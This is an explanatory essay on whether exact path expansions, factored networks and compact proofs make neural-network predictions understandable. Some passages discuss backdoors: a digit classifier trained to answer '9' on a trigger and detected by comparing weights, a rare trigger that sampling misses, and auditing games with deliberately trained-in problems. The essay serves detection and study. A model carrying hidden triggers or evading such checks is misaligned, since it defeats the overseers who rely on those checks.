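The method's computation grows linearly with depth, which avoids the exponential growth of the expansion. But it grows with the fourth power of the layer width, reaching about 3 × 10¹⁴ steps per layer at a width of 4,096. Memory grows with the cube of the width, to about 7 × 10¹⁰ numbers at that width. "Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models" identifies memory as the main obstacle for wide models.

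The guarantee on the error also becomes too strict to help in a deep network. To guarantee that the relative error of the full table stays below ε, the method may discard at most a share of ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) at each connection, by the measure used in the proof, where L is the number of layers. The denominator is 15 for three layers but about 2 billion for 30. As with the bounds on truncation, the real error may be far smaller. The guarantee also covers only the error in the coefficients, and the researchers leave the error in predictions for future work.

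The shortest possible sum can also be hard to find. Its length is the tensor's rank, the smallest number of simple products that add up to the tensor. Standard methods find the rank of a matrix quickly. For tensors with three or more indices, the problem is NP-hard, as the blog post *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) notes, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A bilinear layer with 1,000 internal products is already a sum of 1,000 terms. Checking whether 50 would be enough can be extremely hard, even though running the layer is easy.

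The method above avoids this problem by looking for good directions at each connection, which only requires eigenvectors of matrices. This works because cutting any connection in a tree separates it into two parts. In a tensor network with loops, cutting a connection that is part of a loop leaves its two ends connected by another route. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* suggests that the method can still give meaningful results there, but the guarantee no longer applies.

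### Transformers built to stay factored

Riggs's 500-million-parameter transformers are a step towards using these methods on realistic language models. They needed about 4% more data than standard transformers, though that estimate has wide uncertainty. Nearly all of the increase came from replacing softmax attention, while swapping SwiGLU for bilinear layers made almost no difference. Smaller polynomial models did much worse. Riggs suspects this was because the training settings had been tuned for softmax at that size, so we can't conclude from these runs that the gap closes as models grow.

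Without softmax, a program can also combine the keys with the values first, as in linear attention, and never build the full table of attention weights. For an attention head with 128 dimensions and two multiplied patterns, this takes fewer steps once the text is longer than about 128² = 16,384 tokens. However, such a head can't produce as wide a range of attention patterns as a softmax head.

Existing models may also be convertible. Replacing the factor sigmoid(x) in SwiGLU with sigmoid(βx) and reducing β from 1 to 0 turns the factor into the constant ½ and makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues did this gradually to TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train it. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for the same time without the change, and the gap was still closing. But the conversion leaves softmax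 attention in place.

The main interpretability result for such networks so far in 2026 is a way of comparing them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the layer-by-layer method to calculate the similarity of two polynomial networks from their weights, without running either network. The score reaches 1 only if one network's output is always a positive multiple of the other's. It equals the similarity of their outputs averaged over random inputs from a normal distribution.

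One test of this used an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's answer when a trigger is present. The classifier was trained to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in a corner. Comparisons on clean images missed the change because those images lacked the trigger. The weight-based score dropped, and separate scores for each digit pointed to 9. In another experiment, a network learning modular addition kept reorganising itself long after it reached perfect accuracy on new examples.

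These answers are exact, even though the functions have far too many terms to list. But a similarity score needs a second network, which here was the same model before the attack. The score shows that the rule for 9 has changed but doesn't describe the new rule. It is also an average over random inputs, many of which look like static, so a change in the score may not matter on real photographs.

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes a related use of factoring in PolySAE, a sparse autoencoder that adds products of two and three features when it reconstructs a model's internal vectors. A separate weight for each product would require far too many parameters. PolySAE factors the weights instead, so it needs only about 3% more parameters for the smallest GPT-2.

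### Adding up whole classes of paths

We can also sort the paths into a few classes and calculate each class's total without listing its members. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, does this for transformers with ordinary MLP layers. Since those layers have no exact expansion, Shu replaces each part of the network with its derivative at a particular input. The paths of the resulting linear network add up exactly to the output's response to very small changes, but not to the output itself.

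Shu uses four classes: paths that skip everything, paths through attention only, paths through MLP layers only, and mixed paths through both. Inclusion and exclusion gives the totals from four calculations. First calculate the response of the full linear network, then with the MLP layers switched off, then with attention switched off, and finally with both off. For a single number passing through two layers, suppose attention adds 0.5 times what it receives and the MLP layer then adds −0.4 times what it receives:

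| Parts switched on | Response | Classes included |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | Skip |
| Attention | 1.5² = 2.25 | Skip, attention only |
| MLP layers | 0.6² = 0.36 | Skip, MLP only |
| Both | (1.5 × 0.6)² = 0.81 | All four |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives 1.25 for attention only, and subtracting it from the third gives −0.64 for MLP only. The mixed total is 0.81 − 2.25 − 0.36 + 1 = −0.80. We add 1 at the end because both subtractions removed the skip path. The same four calculations work at any depth, and like the matrix inverse for attribution graphs, they include every path.

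These totals can show that one kind of path works against another. In the example, attention alone would more than double the input, but the mixed paths remove much of the increase. Shu found a similar opposition between attention-only and mixed paths in an image classifier and two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

But the total for a class gives little information about the individual paths in it, and the classes differ greatly in size. With twelve layers, each containing one attention block and one MLP block, there are 16,777,216 paths. One skips every block, 4,095 use only attention blocks, and 4,095 use only MLP blocks. The remaining 16,769,025 are mixed, so a single total covers 99.95% of the paths.

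The choice of classes can reverse the conclusion. Shu measures cancellation by dividing the square of the total by the sum of the squared contributions. A result below 1 means the contributions mostly cancel, and a result above 1 means they mostly reinforce. Suppose four parts each contribute 3 and another four each contribute −1, for a total of 8. Counted separately, the eight parts give 64/40 = 1.6, which looks like reinforcement. Grouped by sign, they contribute 12 and −4, which gives 64/160 = 0.4 and looks like cancellation.

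This happened in a real network that recognises cat and dog breeds. When Shu changed the background of 444 photographs, the 512 channels in the last layer gave an average of 9.26 when taken separately, but 0.91 when grouped by the sign of their weights. On 248 of the photographs, the same contributions reinforced each other by one measure and cancelled by the other.

Large classes can also hide cancellation. In the two language models, Shu studied a direction that encodes whether two named entities share an attribute. With four classes, the direction's contributions cancelled only slightly more than those of a random direction, by 0.03 in Qwen and 0.05 in Llama. Shu then split the last MLP layer into a selected group of units and the rest, without changing the total response. The differences grew to 0.11 and 0.17, mostly because the selected units opposed others in the same layer. Shu chose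 the units on separate examples and tested them on 256 new pairs of names, so the result is unlikely to come from picking units that happened to fit. However, the study is a single-author preprint, and it measures responses to small changes.

Using more classes would show more of this, but each new kind of part doubles the number of classes. Separating early attention from late attention, and early MLP layers from late ones, gives four kinds and so 16 classes. If each of the 24 blocks in the twelve-layer example were its own kind, there would be 2²⁴ classes with one path in each, which is the full expansion again.

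## What counts as understanding a prediction, and how it has been tested

Truncating, pruning and factoring all change what a person has to look at. Whether the result helps anyone understand a prediction depends on what we mean by understanding. People use the word for at least four things:

- having the exact formula that produces the output,
- being able to work out the output by hand,
- being able to predict how the output would change if the input or the network changed,
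- having a short summary that is right in most cases.

A person can have one of these without the others. The one-layer attention-only model with twelve heads is a good test case because its formula is complete and has only thirteen terms.

### Four tests of a one-layer model

Elhage and colleagues say that whether they fully understand such a model depends on what "fully" means. They think no algorithmic mystery remains, and they compare the model to the giant linear regression mentioned earlier and to a large database that someone knows how to query. But they add that, without further work on summarizing it, the model contains far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

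Reading the 2.5 billion entries of one head's OV table at one entry per second would take 79 years. Each head also has a QK table of the same size, and the direct term adds one more table, so reading all 25 tables in the model would take about 2,000 years.

The factored form is much smaller. If the head's internal vectors have 64 numbers, a common size, two matrices with 6.4 million numbers in total determine the whole OV table, which has about 390 times as many entries. But no single number in those matrices refers to a pair of tokens. To find the effect of "keep" on "mind", we have to multiply 64 pairs of numbers and add the results. In the expanded table, that effect is a single entry, as it is for every other pair of tokens.

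In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction by hand in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Researchers still use the idea. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

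Lipton also points out that a model can be large even if each prediction takes little work. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but a prediction follows only one route through them. The one-layer transformer is similar when we need the logit of only one possible next token. For a text of ten tokens, its twelve heads have 120 attention weights to calculate. The logit then takes 120 multiplications, plus one entry from the direct term's table. Leaving aside position and normalisation, a person with a calculator could finish in an afternoon. But finding the most likely next token requires all 50,000 logits, or six million multiplications, which would take almost two years without a break at ten seconds each.

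Lipton doesn't consider any type of model interpretable in itself. A linear model with enough variables, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Some changes to the one-layer model are easy to predict. Removing a head subtracts exactly that head's term from the logits, because no later layer responds to the removal. The effect of changing the text is harder to predict, because softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores, which the OV table doesn't show. In the earlier invented example, a head gave "keep" a weight of 0.8 and added 2.4 to the logit of "mind". Suppose the exponentiated score of "keep" is 8 and those of the other tokens total 2. If we add a word with an exponentiated score of 6, the weight of "keep" falls to 8/16 = 0.5, and its contribution to "mind" falls to 1.5.

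We can make other predictions without looking up any entries in the tables. For example, anyone who knows that a single head can't relate all three tokens can expect mistakes like "keep … in bay".

Individual entries can mislead, though. Elhage and colleagues note that one of a head's weights may be zero only because another head does the same job. Lipton similarly warns that in a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

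The summary "ten of the twelve heads mainly copy" is easy to remember, but it doesn't include how often it fails. Elhage and colleagues based it on the eigenvalues of the OV tables. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. However, a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it supposedly copies.

The head doesn't always raise the same token it copies from, either. A vocabulary may store "Ralph" with a space in front as one token, but split the name into "R" and "alph" without the space. Elhage and colleagues found heads that, at "R", take information from an earlier "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Someone who had only the summary would expect the head to raise the logit of the whole name.

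### What people do with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested which of these abilities people gain from seeing a model's formula. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used all eight features participants could see, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients, including $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw the model as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two versions gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of them. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers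 presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, while those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even people who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result. The formula that made people worse at predicting the output had only eight terms, far fewer than the expansion of almost any network.

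Being able to simulate the two-feature model didn't lead to better decisions. On typical apartments, people with any version of the model did better than people without one, but worse than the model alone. Those who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those who had the eight-feature black box.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake by the model. One of them had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price. People who could see the coefficients corrected this inflated price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people, using prices divided by ten to be more typical of the United States, gave the same result.

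There were two likely explanations. The coefficients might have distracted people from the strange layout, or people who had correctly guessed the model's high price might have kept their own estimate close to that guess, an effect known as anchoring. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before seeing any model, and the visible coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. This result fits both explanations.

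The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction. The coefficients still made people worse at correcting mistakes, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual layout, the coefficients no longer had a significant effect, which supports the idea that they had distracted people.

A visible formula can still help people find mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the coefficients to design the strange apartments. They could see that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so they knew where it would fail. Unlike the participants, who were pricing apartments, they were looking for failures. The researchers also note that they tested only one kind of model, on one task, with people who had no special training.

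*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features shown affects people's ability to recognise the more accurate model. The estimated effect was 0.02 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). Showing fewer features may therefore help people imitate a model without helping them judge it.

*Proto-lm* (2023) tested simulatability with a language model that classifies text. Human annotators saw explanations based on typical examples and tried to reproduce the model's decisions. They succeeded more often with these explanations than with those from three well-known methods that score the importance of parts of the input. However, people can often classify a sentence themselves, so they may agree with an accurate model without knowing how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes behavioural analysis,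 which studies only inputs and outputs, from mechanistic analysis, which also examines the computations between them. A person can pass a simulatability test with behavioural knowledge alone.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Another approach measures understanding without human participants. We can always prove how accurate a model is by running it on every possible input, but this requires no understanding. If we know how the model works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate with much less computation.

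In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two measurements. They measure the length of the proof, which they estimate by counting arithmetic operations, and the tightness of the bound, which is how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation.

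Gross and colleagues trained 151 attention-only transformers, each with one layer and one head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. Each model's expansion has a direct term and a term for the head. The main mechanism is simple. The head gives more attention weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a number 10 larger than another gets more than 200,000 times the weight.

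The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the expansion to show that it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. If the model is correct on the relevant ones, it must also be correct on the inputs that mix them. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Even shorter proofs use the fact that the attention scores depend mostly on the size of the earlier number.

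Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Use the expansion | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also use a cheaper error bound for the QK table | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

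The last column counts the numbers we would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. For the brute-force proof, these numbers are the 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

The shorter proofs leave less unexplained but guarantee less. The model's actual accuracy can be higher than a guaranteed 70.2%, because the proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. More faithful explanations should therefore give tighter bounds, and Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this. Proofs that replaced the QK table with its single strongest pattern tended to guarantee more for models in which that pattern was more dominant.

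These measurements test how much of the model's accuracy follows from the summary, not whether a person understands the model. "Give the largest number the most weight and copy it" is easy to grasp and covers almost every case. Yet even the short proofs in the table take about two million operations, which nobody would follow by hand. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part about the OV table much, although they knew that the OV table mainly copied. They also say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

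### Errors without a pattern

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The QK table is a product of four matrices. If we multiply them first and then replace the table with its strongest pattern, the error is small. If we instead simplify each matrix and assume that their errors combine in the worst way, the error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guarantees almost nothing.

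For example, suppose that each of ten steps adds an error of 0.01 and might triple any error it receives. The worst case is

0.01 × (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁹) ≈ 295

But if the steps don't amplify the errors, and the errors are unrelated, they typically total only about 0.03. We could find the real error by doing the full calculation, which the proof was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small. If so, a network could have an excellent short summary but no short proof that it works.

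### Proofs for other small networks

Gross and colleagues' transformers had no MLP layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the method to the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had run this layer on every input and found what it computes, but not how.

Yip and colleagues found that its 512 neurons fall into groups, each with its own frequency k. Within a group, the neurons act like the thin rectangles that approximate the area under a curve. If the inputs are a and b and a possible answer is c, the area is

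∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ goes once around a circle. Each neuron provides one value of φ. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer, so this answer gets the highest score. Nobody has to interpret the neurons' contributions one by one, because their sum approximates an integral with a simple value. Yip and colleagues could then put a useful limit on the approximation error without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. This limit applies to the MLP layer, so it isn't a guarantee of the whole model's accuracy.

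In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a third explanation that covers both teams' findings.

The proof constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then compares the correct answer's lead in the idealised network with the largest possible difference between that network and the real one. If the correct answer leads by 5 and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. Because the idealised network is symmetrical, running it once gives the lead for all 14,400 inputs.

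For 45 of 100 networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it took about a third of the time needed to try every input. For about half, it guaranteed nothing. The researchers examined these failures and found that many of the networks departed from the explanation in specific ways, so the failed proofs had revealed gaps in the researchers' understanding.

A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, because a proof can also fail when its estimates are more pessimistic than necessary. But they also repeated the experiments that the earlier team had used to support its explanation, which involved changing something inside the network and observing the effect. They chose a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results still seemed to support the explanation. An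 explanation can therefore predict the effects of some changes correctly and still be wrong, which is a reason for caution about the similar tests of pruned networks.

### Attempts on language models

In these studies, researchers had to write a proof by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a separate network that learns one set of features to describe activity in many layers at once. The proof treats each feature as if it acted alone and counts any interaction between features as an error. These errors can grow from layer to layer. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the resulting bound guaranteed nothing about the whole model, though the bounds for individual MLP layers were still informative.

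The researchers then trained the crosscoder so that one feature would dominate each neuron's input. In one layer, keeping only the dominant feature preserved 63% of the performance recovered by the full set, compared with 10% without this training. So part of the interaction came from how the crosscoder described the model. But stronger versions of this training made the full reconstruction less accurate.

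In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested substitute networks like the ones in attribution graphs. They proved upper limits on how far a substitute's output could differ from the original's when words in the text are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, these limits grew in later layers, and they argue that the limits became too large for meaningful interpretation. Overestimation can't fully explain the growth, because the actual differences they found by searching for bad cases also grew.

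Retraining one substitute with such changes in mind reduced its guaranteed maximum error by about 90%. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee for only two or three of its 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases. The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time, because the proof software can't yet handle the full model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which gives guarantees for pruned circuits, reports the same limit for state-of-the-art models.

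Gross and colleagues suggested estimating what usually happens, which avoids the build-up of worst-case errors. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs. Their method tracks the averages of the neurons' values, how those values vary together, and sometimes more complicated statistics, from one layer to the next. Given the same amount of computation, it outperformed sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

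These networks had random weights, so the result may not carry over to trained ones. The researchers also expect the error to grow with depth. The method gives an estimate without a guarantee. It calculates the estimate efficiently from detailed information about the weights, but it doesn't produce an explanation a person could read.

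## Whether an exact account must be an understandable one

There is a simple argument that anyone who has an exact expansion should be able to understand the prediction:

1. The sum contains everything that determines the prediction.
2. A person can understand each term alone.
3. Anyone who understands the terms and can add understands the prediction.

Elhage and colleagues make a similar claim when they expand their one-layer model. They say that each path term is "tractable to understand", that we can reason about it independently, and that the terms add up to the model's behaviour. This is most plausible for their own model, whose expansion has only thirteen terms.

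The first premise is the strongest. For a network of bilinear layers, it is true of every input. With frozen attention patterns, it is true only if we take the patterns as given, so the sum doesn't explain why each head attended where it did. The sum also covers only the logits. If "fox" has a logit of 9 and its only serious rival has 5, the model gives "fox" a probability of about 98%. If the rival has 10, the probability is 27%, although every term in the sum for "fox" is the same. Explaining the probability therefore requires the sums for the other tokens too.

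### Whether a long path means anything alone

Some paths through two heads clearly have a meaning. Elhage and colleagues argue that a virtual attention head is best thought of as a unit, because it has its own attention pattern and its own OV matrix. They suggest that such heads could suit small jobs, like checking earlier pronouns to see whether a text is in the first or third person. An ordinary head can move much more information than these jobs require.

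A path through twelve heads is harder to interpret. We could describe each head in a phrase and join the phrases, but the errors would compound. If each phrase captures 90% of what its head does, and these fractions multiply, the description captures 81% of a two-head path and only 28% of a twelve-head path. Most paths in the model with twelve layers of twelve heads are about that long.

We also have little reason to expect a typical long path to perform a specific function. Training adjusts the weights of heads, so it can't change one path without changing a huge number of others that share its heads. Most long paths are probably side effects of heads that are useful for other reasons.

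Even an attention head with a clear function doesn't always perform it. Elhage and colleagues found that an induction head attends to the first token and does nothing when there is no earlier match. The exact expansion for that text still includes every path through the head.

Some terms can only be understood together with others. One example is a term that a later head cancels. The direct term is a milder example because it fills in whatever the other terms don't handle, so we have to know what they do to know why it has the values it does.

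### From the parts to the whole

Suppose we grant the second premise anyway. The twelve-layer model has 2.3 × 10¹³ paths, which is about 2,900 for each of the world's eight billion people. If everyone studied one path per second, they would finish in 49 minutes and could add up their results to get the exact logit of "fox". Somebody would have understood each term, but it's quite possible that nobody would know why the model predicted "fox".

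So the third premise has to mean that one person understands all the terms together, and remembering them all isn't enough for that. Someone who understands the prediction would notice, for example, that a billion of the terms all help to copy a word from earlier in the text. This isn't stated in the list. A mind that could hold the whole list might spot such patterns easily, but its understanding would come from spotting them rather than from holding the list.

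Elhage and colleagues compare the one-layer model to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. They call the model "a compressed Chinese room" and say that expanding it leaves a giant pile of cards. Each card is readable, so the model comes close to meeting the first two premises, but it fails the third because there are too many cards.

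We can also understand a sum without understanding its terms, as Yip and colleagues did when they explained a layer's neurons through a single integral.

### A proof that nobody can read through

Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about a similar case since the 1970s. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Appel and Haken recount that Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852, and that they proved the theorem 124 years later with the help of a computer.

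Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, describe how the proof of the four colour theorem works. It supposes that some maps need five colours and takes the smallest one. It then lists arrangements of countries and shows that this map must contain at least one of them, but that a map containing any of them can't be the smallest, which is a contradiction. Alfred Kempe thought in 1879 that four cases would do. Appel and Haken needed more than a thousand, which were impractical to work through by hand.

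Appel remembered that people over 40 in an early audience couldn't believe a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 couldn't believe that of a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour proof changes what we mean by "proof". As Secco and Pereira reconstruct the argument, proofs traditionally have three features: they convince people, people can survey them, and people can write them out in a formal language. The four-colour proof has the first and third but not the second, because nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime. We trust the result because we trust the machine, and we trust machines on the basis of experience. Tymoczko concluded that the computer's run was a kind of experiment, and that we know the theorem the way we know a result in natural science.

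His critics disagreed with different parts of this:

- Paul Teller thought Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If I can't follow a good mathematician's long proof, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense.
- Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the calculations have an empirical side but denied that this was new. A person who calculates by hand also relies on not having slipped.
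- Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that we know the theorem partly from experience. But he added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, makes a point close to the second. He asks why mathematicians, who already have to trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, shouldn't also trust some software.

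The worry about errors has since become much weaker. Gonthier reports in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, fully checked a later version of the proof. But this may not resolve what bothered people most. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true, and that people also wanted to understand the proof. Thomas describes a new, still computer-assisted proof in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, and he too says that the result is "not yet fully understood".

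### How far the comparison goes

Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean checking every step and sometimes to mean taking in the whole argument at a glance. Following O. Bradley Bassler, they call the first local surveyability and the second global surveyability. The four-colour proof lacks local surveyability but is arguably globally surveyable, because a person can see why checking all the cases would be enough.

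Nobody can read an exact expansion with 2.3 × 10¹³ terms, but anyone who knows how to multiply out brackets can see why the terms must add up to the logit.

This overview contains no information about the particular prediction, since the same reasoning would apply if the model had predicted "dog" or if its weights were random. A reader can learn from an outline of the four-colour proof why no map can be a counterexample, but the outline of an expansion only shows why multiplying out doesn't change the answer.

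A second difference is that mathematicians didn't know whether the four-colour theorem was true until they had the proof, whereas we can find out what a network predicts by running it. The expansion is therefore only worth having if it helps us see why the network made the prediction or what it would do in other cases.

The cases in the proof are also more independent than the terms in a sum, because each case either works or doesn't, and no case can cancel another. One failed case would leave the proof incomplete, whereas we can often drop a term from a sum and hardly change the total, so approximation is a much more natural option for networks than for proofs.

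### Leaving things out on purpose

Some philosophers of science think that leaving things out can improve understanding. On this view, an exact account may be worse than an approximate one, even for a reader with unlimited patience.

The standard example is a gas. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A complete record of their movements would determine the pressure exactly, but it would be a poor explanation of why halving the volume roughly doubles the pressure. The usual explanation treats the molecules as points that never collide with each other. This is false, but it makes clear that the result depends on how often molecules hit the walls.

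Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that we learn from an idealisation like this one, which sets the collisions to zero, that collisions make no difference to what we are explaining. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls such devices "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they can contribute to understanding by making important features easier to see. Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), proposes as a test that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations.

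The transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers do well on de Regt's test. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the input is 63, 62, 62, 62, the three 62s together get a weight of 3 for every 3.4 that the 63 gets, so the 63 receives only 53% of the attention. We can therefore guess that the model is most likely to go wrong on inputs like this one. That would be hard to work out from a list of the model's logits on all 16.8 million inputs, although the list is exact.

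I find this a convincing case against the idea that a more exact account always gives better understanding. But Strevens's version requires that the omitted details make no difference. We have good physical reasons to believe this about a gas, but we have to check it for a network.

### Rare behaviour

An account is hardest to check for rare behavior. Suppose one term adds 20 to a logit, but only in the one text in a million that contains a certain trigger. Another term adds 0.1 to the logit in every text. If we rank the terms by their average squared size, the first scores 400 / 1,000,000 = 0.0004 and the second scores 0.01. The second term looks 25 times as important, though it hardly matters and the first could completely change what the model does when the trigger appears.

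Testing the simplified account on ordinary text probably wouldn't reveal the mistake. A random sample of 100,000 texts has about a 90% chance of not containing the trigger. The account would then match the model almost perfectly on the sample.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that a model will never do something. The idealised account might explain very well what the model usually does, but the guarantee has to cover what it does the rest of the time.

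An inexact account can support a guarantee if we prove a limit on how much the omitted terms could add up to on any input. Compact proofs work this way, although their limits are often too loose to be useful.

An exact account also doesn't automatically give us a guarantee about how the model will behave. With frozen attention patterns, we can't use the expansion of one text to learn about a trigger in another. With a polynomial network, we would still have to find out whether any input makes the polynomial dangerously large. Two bilinear layers are enough to produce a polynomial of degree 4, and even deciding whether such a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard. So we could have the complete formula and still not know whether the model has a rare and harmful behaviour.

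Neel Nanda, who co-wrote "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", has become more cautious about what mechanistic interpretability can provide. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in its introduction to an interview with him that he still finds it very useful, but in a different way than he first expected. He also sees a risk that people will rely on it as a complete solution.

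### The exact sum as a check

A more modest use for exactness is to check simpler accounts. Because the terms add up to the output, we can calculate the total of the terms we left out without listing them. If the logit of "fox" is 9.0 and the terms in our explanation add up to 8.2, the missing terms contribute 0.8.

Researchers who explain a model by changing parts of it don't automatically learn how much they have explained. Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss how this can mislead a researcher who strengthens some mechanism, sees the expected effect, and concludes that this mechanism is how the model does the task. Greenblatt points out that the experiment only shows that the mechanism is part of how the model does it. There may be a "huge tail" of other small mechanisms, and people often don't report what fraction of the effect they have explained.

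We should look at the remainder on many texts, preferably including strange ones, because it may be small on one text only because the missing terms happen to cancel there. This won't catch every rare trigger, but it will show when an explanation covers much less than its author thinks.

### Why Redwood changed its mind

Redwood Research had a similar experience in 2022. Shlegeris had been leading work on causal scrubbing, which scores an explanation of a network by shuffling everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. Suppose an explanation claims that a head only responds to whether the previous word has a capital letter. We can then replace the head's output with its output on a different text, as long as the previous word has a capital letter in both texts or in neither. If the claim is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

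Redwood applied this to several explanations proposed over the years, and the scores were unimpressive. Shlegeris says the results shook them, because they had thought the explanations were good. Greenblatt felt that the literature had overstated the field's understanding, though he says they may not have read it carefully enough. His own attempt to explain how small models choose between "is" and "was" had also turned up a mess of small rules.

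During a week's break in a training course in about December 2022, Shlegeris wondered whether mechanistic interpretability was worth so much effort. He and Greenblatt tried to list problems that nobody could solve without looking inside a model. For many of these, the sensible first project didn't involve producing an explanation that a person could understand. Greenblatt says that for any specific use there was very often an easier approach.

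Greenblatt thinks later work fits this. In auditing games, researchers try to find a problem that someone has deliberately trained into a model. He says that noticing a few individual active features has been enough so far, and that weak tools would plausibly have worked too. But he also says it's hard to show that a complicated method beats a simple one without very good benchmarks, so the lack of evidence for deeper understanding may be partly due to the tests.

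There is also a more general reason for doubt. Biologists can talk about proteins because the parts of a protein are attached to each other, so they interact with each other far more than with anything else. Shlegeris thinks neural networks probably have no comparable clumps. On this view, the network's own mathematics is exact, and every simpler description loses quite a lot.

If that's right, we can't expect to find an account of a language model that is both exact and readable. I would treat this as a reasonable guess for now. It rests largely on experience with small models, much of it unpublished, and Greenblatt warns that the results may not fully transfer to larger ones, although he thinks size mostly doesn't help. Huang and colleagues did recover short programs that closely match some small networks trained on a single task. Shlegeris still thinks interpretability research is worthwhile,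 though for different reasons than he started with.

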